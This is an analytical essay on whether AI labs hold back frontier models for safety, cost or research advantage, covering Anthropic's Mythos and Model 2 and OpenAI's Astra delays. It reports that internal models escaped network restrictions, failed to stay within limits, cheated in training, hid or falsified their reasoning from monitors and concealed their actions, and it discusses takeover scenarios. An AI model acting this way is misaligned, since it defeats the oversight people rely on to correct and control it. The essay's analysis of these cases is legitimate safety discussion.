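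Google's and Meta's AI labs can absorb a bad year more easily because their parent companies have advertising income. Even so, Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so it too needs outside investors to believe in its spending. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could overrule shareholders who wanted a release, though a fall in the share price would still affect him.

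Governments might value a research lead for reasons unrelated to sales. In the scenario AI 2027, the White House plans to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres if America's lead is threatened. However, roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and a record third of American wealth depends on those shares, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A government that supported a lab withholding its models for national security would still have reason to worry if one of the market's largest companies let its sales fall.

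More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of pacing AI development. Axios reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta accept that competitive pressure keeps any one lab from slowing down alone. The petition does not cover releases, and a lab that withholds a model can keep researching at full speed. But agreed limits on releases would solve A's problem with investors, because B could not take A's customers while A waited.

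## Models that labs built and held back, and why

Since 2019, AI labs have held back some finished models, usually citing safety. In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain also cites danger when it withholds Agent-2, but it mainly wants to focus on its own research. Real labs could be doing the same, and their behaviour during each delay is some evidence of their motives.

### GPT-2, GPT-4 and the rumours of 2025

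In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible fake news, and kept the full version to itself for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages from May and published the full model in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared and people could get similar models elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. Some researchers had dismissed the delay as a publicity stunt. GPT-2 was far too weak to help anyone build its successor, so faster research was not a reason to hold it back.

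OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of testing the model and adjusting its behaviour. Meanwhile, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on a weaker model and gained millions of users. No competitor had a better model on sale, so OpenAI could take its time.

In January 2025 the blogger Alberto Romero speculated that OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 but kept it internal because a very large model was worth more for training smaller ones than as an expensive product. There were similar rumours that Anthropic had used an unreleased model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Dario Amodei denied the same month. The supposed motive in both cases was the cost of running large models, and neither rumour depended on AI speeding up research.

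### Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public learned of the model a month later, when Anthropic accidentally left a draft announcement in a public data store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported that early-access customers were already trying it.

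On 7 April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. It would not release the model to the public without safeguards for its most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but with filters that block more requests, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's researchers had a Mythos-class model for about three and a half months before the public did.

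In Mythos Preview's system card, Anthropic attributed the decision to hold the model back to a "large increase in capabilities". The security evidence is strong. Opus 4.6, then the best Claude on sale, had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, while Anthropic's Logan Graham told Axios that Mythos Preview could find tens of thousands. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. Anthropic also offered the partners up to $100 million in free usage, which is consistent with its stated reason.

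Compute cost probably contributed to the decision to hold the model back. The leaked draft described the model as larger than Opus, expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic was short of compute that spring and was already limiting customers' use of cheaper models. Graham said that Anthropic had never formally planned to put this version on general sale, so the April announcement may not have cancelled any expected revenue.

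Anthropic also used the model heavily for research. In the March poll, taken before the limited release, its research staff typically reported a fourfold gain. But withholding the model did not create that gain. At most, it gave Anthropic secrecy, a research tool that competitors lacked, and more free compute.

Anthropic gave up much of the secrecy on 7 April by announcing what the model could do. It also gave the model to Microsoft and to Google, whose DeepMind lab is a direct competitor. The partners agreed to use it for defensive security work, so they did not get an unrestricted research assistant. Even so, a lab mainly trying to keep a tool from its rivals would hardly have started with Google. The most plausible research gain from the delay is therefore the compute it freed. By June Anthropic was more concerned about rivals, since it blocked Fable 5 from helping with frontier AI research.

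### Anthropic's sales while it held Mythos back

If a lab loses customers by withholding its best model, some sign of that should appear in Anthropic's sales. The run rates below are quarterly revenue multiplied by four.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Run rate | Growth on the previous quarter | Who could use a Mythos-class model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | – | Staff from 24 February, then a few testers |
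| April to June | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | 147% | Selected partners, then the public in June |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | $68 billion | 46% | The public, through Fable 5 |

Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The company grew fastest in the quarter when it withheld Mythos from the public for the longest time, and more slowly once customers could buy Fable 5. Withholding a good model wouldn't raise sales, so other factors must have driven the growth.

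Anthropic kept releasing better models, though not its best one. It had released Opus 4.6 in February, the same week that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and followed it with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Rivals also held models back. In April OpenAI was already finalising a model with powers similar to Mythos's, which it planned to offer to only a small set of companies, according to Axios. Graham had thought other companies would take six to 18 months to release one. In June Sam Altman told staff that GPT-5.6 would start as a limited preview for a small group of partners, The Information reported. For much of the spring, a customer who left Anthropic over Mythos probably could not have bought an equivalent model elsewhere.

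The compute shortage makes the sales figures even harder to interpret. Anthropic could not fully serve the demand for its existing models, so selling Mythos might mostly have moved chips from one group of customers to another. Anthropic could have earned more from those chips by charging a higher price for Mythos, or less if each request took much more computing. The publicity around Mythos may also have attracted customers to the models that were on sale.

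We can't measure what withholding Mythos cost Anthropic, because we don't know what the company would have earned by selling it, and no comparable lab released such a model under the same shortage. The case does show that a lab can keep its strongest model from the public for a few months during very fast growth, if its other models are competitive and its rivals are also cautious. Anthropic was not declining to match a stronger public model, so the case is poor evidence about what would happen to a lab that did.

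### Model 2, which Anthropic kept for its own use

In August Anthropic disclosed Model 2, a model stronger than Mythos 5 that it had no plans to release. Its report covered events up to 15 July, so the company already had the model by then. Staff used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks that a model carries out over many steps on its own), according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

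Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to release, which is not a safety reason. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* describes the model as too powerful to publish, but also reports that Anthropic found it no worse aligned than Mythos 5 before approving it for internal use. Because Anthropic was not planning a release, it did not run its full set of tests on Model 2, so results from the full set cannot be why it withheld the model.

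Model 2's scores are consistent with a research tool. It was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out some general skills because the model was for internal work. He also thinks Anthropic might have worried that releasing it would speed up others, or that it was too dangerous. Anthropic told Axios nothing that supports either of those explanations, though a company would have little reason to volunteer that it wanted to deny rivals a tool.

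Model 2 comes closest to A's choice in the opening example. thezvi called it probably the best model in the world, and Anthropic kept it internal during a quarter when he thought Anthropic's public models compared poorly with OpenAI's. But Anthropic probably gave up little business, because it was already selling Fable 5, which was only about a month of general progress behind. According to Axios, customers complained about the price of the Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's handling of their data and refusals of legitimate requests, and selling Model 2 would not have fixed those complaints. It is still unknown whether Anthropic would also reserve a model for its own researchers if customers badly wanted it.

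If Anthropic trained later public models on data that Model 2 generated, customers may have gotten some of Model 2's abilities through those models. Anthropic has not published enough about its training to confirm this.

### OpenAI's delayed and unreleased models

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 that came from a model it had not released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, mentions the model as an example of what unreleased systems can do but gives no specific reason why OpenAI held it back. No public evidence shows that it speeds up AI research, which is different work from proving theorems. Publishing proofs does let a lab advertise a lead to investors while keeping the model private, because mathematicians can check a proof without using the model that wrote it. In November, the week Anthropic's shares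 began trading, one of its mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had built with an unreleased version of Claude.

OpenAI briefly delayed GPT-6 Astra in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It released the model two days later and restricted the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. OpenAI's researchers may have had Astra during the delay, if Willison was right about the jump in their spending on coding agents. But Reuters reported that OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. The pause therefore interrupted some of the research that a lab secretly holding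 back a model for its own research would have wanted to protect.

Safety incidents over the summer had also changed attitudes inside the labs. A source told Axios that researchers had real concerns (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). After an internal research model got round its network restrictions, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A lab progressing at 1.5 times its ordinary speed would lose about half a month of ordinary progress in a complete 11-day halt.

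During that pause, Reuters reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only days earlier, and thezvi considered it clearly the best model on sale. OpenAI put off a release that might have helped it compete with Opus 5.5, and its stated reason was unrelated to research speed. Outsiders cannot tell how many customers OpenAI lost as a result.

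### Whether safety was a cover for research

If a lab were using safety as a cover for holding back a model, we would expect it to keep using the model at full speed, keep it away from competitors, and go on withholding it after fixing the safety problem. We can compare the cases on those points.

| Model | Internal use during the delay | Access for outsiders | Motive that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
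| Claude Mythos Preview | Continued | More than 40 organisations, including Google; the public got its successor with filters | Security, with compute cost contributing |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Heavy | None | Research use |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Used for mathematics | Published results only | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | Partly paused | General release after about a month | Safety |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Training of top models paused for 11 days | None | Safety |

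None of these cases closely resembles OpenBrain's behaviour with Agent-2. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with a competitor and sold a filtered successor, and it did not cite any danger when it held back Model 2. OpenAI stopped some of its own research, which a lab pretending to be worried would have had no reason to do.

Still, a research benefit could influence these decisions without anyone lying about safety. A delay hurts a lab less if its staff can keep using the model, so managers may more readily accept a safety argument for a long delay. The dates are consistent with this, since Anthropic kept Mythos-class models from the public for three and a half months while its own staff used them, whereas OpenAI halted training for only 11 days. But two decisions by two companies, about different risks, are not enough to establish the pattern. A better test would compare similar risks at one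 lab and see whether it delays a release for longer when its researchers can keep using the model.

Most of this evidence comes from the labs themselves, which choose what to disclose. The public knows about Model 2 only because Anthropic described it in a risk report, and it learned about Mythos Preview sooner because of the leak.

### The debate over internal-only models

By November 2026 some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing new frontier models. Mills's Axios report of 24 November cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to sell. One proposal was to reserve future frontier models for internal deployment, and another was to stop training new models altogether. Insiders disagreed about whether researchers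 could solve the control problem.

The employees gave two main reasons for concern. First, as models get better at earning rewards in training, they also get better at cheating, which can include bypassing safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

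An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. According to unwire.hk, neither company has announced a decision to stop public releases.

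Sources who worry about safety are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article cannot show how common these views are. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, which implies that the employees thought releasing the models would be profitable. Mills does not report anyone arguing that a lab should hold back a model because it would earn more by using it for research.

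A lab with an internal-only policy would have the same arrangement as OpenBrain, whatever its motive. Mills describes one possible compromise, in which companies would sell products for business, science or mathematics that rely on their models, without giving customers direct access to the models. If a rival sold its best model directly, a company's ability to keep customers would depend on how many tasks its products covered.

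### Delaying release while internal use continues

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an AI Futures Project blog post whose author speaks only for himself, argues that keeping models for internal use only is usually a mistake on safety grounds. He recommends against delaying a public release unless the lab also slows development and internal use.

He argues that testing a model before public release comes too late if the lab has already used it internally to build a more capable successor. If the first model has goals its makers did not intend, it could pass them on, and the successor might then be powerful enough to take control from humans. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 builds the misaligned Agent-5 inside OpenBrain long before the public can use either.

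Delay also has drawbacks, in the author's view. The public and governments understand less about what AI can do, and a few people hold more of the power it gives. Outside researchers have weaker models to study and use for safety work. He thinks a limited release leaves most of these problems in place.

He accepts that public models can help criminals and hostile states. He writes that delaying a dangerous model probably reduces misuse in the short run, but the effect over one to five years is less clear. A lab could keep a large gap permanently so that defenders always had better AI than attackers. That would take discipline and a lot of money, and a sudden release after a long gap could catch society unprepared.

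He concludes that Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training it, because the model did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. I think this is the weakest part of his argument. In April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, and a release in February would have let attackers look for the same ones. Harm well short of a global catastrophe could justify a delay of a few months while companies repair their software. *The Oracle's Gambit*, which compared general release with giving defenders a head start, suggests looking at the size of the jump from the previous model, and by Anthropic's account this jump was large.

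The post drew little debate in its comments. One reader concluded that labs should delay development and internal use, as the subtitle already said. Another asked why the post focused on takeover by publicly released models when internal ones seemed much riskier. The author himself raises a stronger objection, that delaying public release might be a first step towards delaying internal use, in which case criticising release delays could make internal ones less likely. He asks people who support delays for this reason to say so openly.

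Internal use may also help a lab discover a model's flaws before millions of people have it, though the author would rather see labs start with less sensitive work than AI research. Anthropic's experience gives some support to both sides. After watching Mythos Preview in use, Anthropic rated the risk from the model's misbehaviour as very low, though higher than for earlier models. But it had also seen earlier versions conceal their actions in rare cases.

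Danger to the public can justify withholding a model from customers, but a lab in A's position that cites this danger while using the model to build its successor needs a separate argument that the internal use is safe.

### Limits from governments and agreements between labs

Outside restrictions can also stop a lab from matching rivals' releases, even if its research has not sped up. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to make sure the safeguards were adequate, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). President Trump had signed an executive order that month telling agencies to set up voluntary pre-release testing. The government also used export controls to delay the deployment of Fable 5.

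The effect of a government restriction depends on which labs it covers. If it covers only A, A loses customers to B much as it would by choosing to wait, though investors may be more forgiving. If it also covers B, B cannot sell a stronger model, so A has nothing to match.

By the earlier break-even rule, Anthropic acting alone would lose more compute through lost sales than the roughly 7% it freed by keeping its best model internal. If a common limit cut the lost sales to 5%, because customers had nowhere better to go, Anthropic's future compute would shrink by only 2% to 4%. That is less than it freed, so it would benefit even if AI gave its researchers no help.

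*Beware delaying public deployment* points out that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to take steps before releasing a powerful model, such as publishing a risk assessment. These duties add work to each release but don't limit how good the model can be. Because they apply mainly at the point of release, they make internal use slightly more attractive.

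In September, lab leaders were urging governments and competitors to impose restraint that no lab could safely adopt alone, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" for the industry, which labs would exceed only as they came to understand how their models behave, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026). He also published figures on OpenAI's training progress, and Altman said he hoped the field could agree.

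Pachocki's proposal would limit development as well as releases. That matters for A because a limit on releases alone would let every lab move compute into research and widen the gap between its internal and public models, which the AI Futures post warns against. Under such a limit, the lab with the fastest research would gain most. When Anthropic kept using Model 2 in August while OpenAI delayed Astra, an analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that a leading lab that did not pause internally would most likely reach human-level AI first.

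A limit on releases would be easier to enforce than a limit on development, though, because anyone can see what a lab sells. Few outsiders can see what it trains, so a limit on development would need inspectors or trustworthy records of compute use. Either limit would also have to cover enough of the market. American labs compete with increasingly capable Chinese models that anyone can download, so an agreement among American companies alone could leave A having to match a Chinese model instead of B's.
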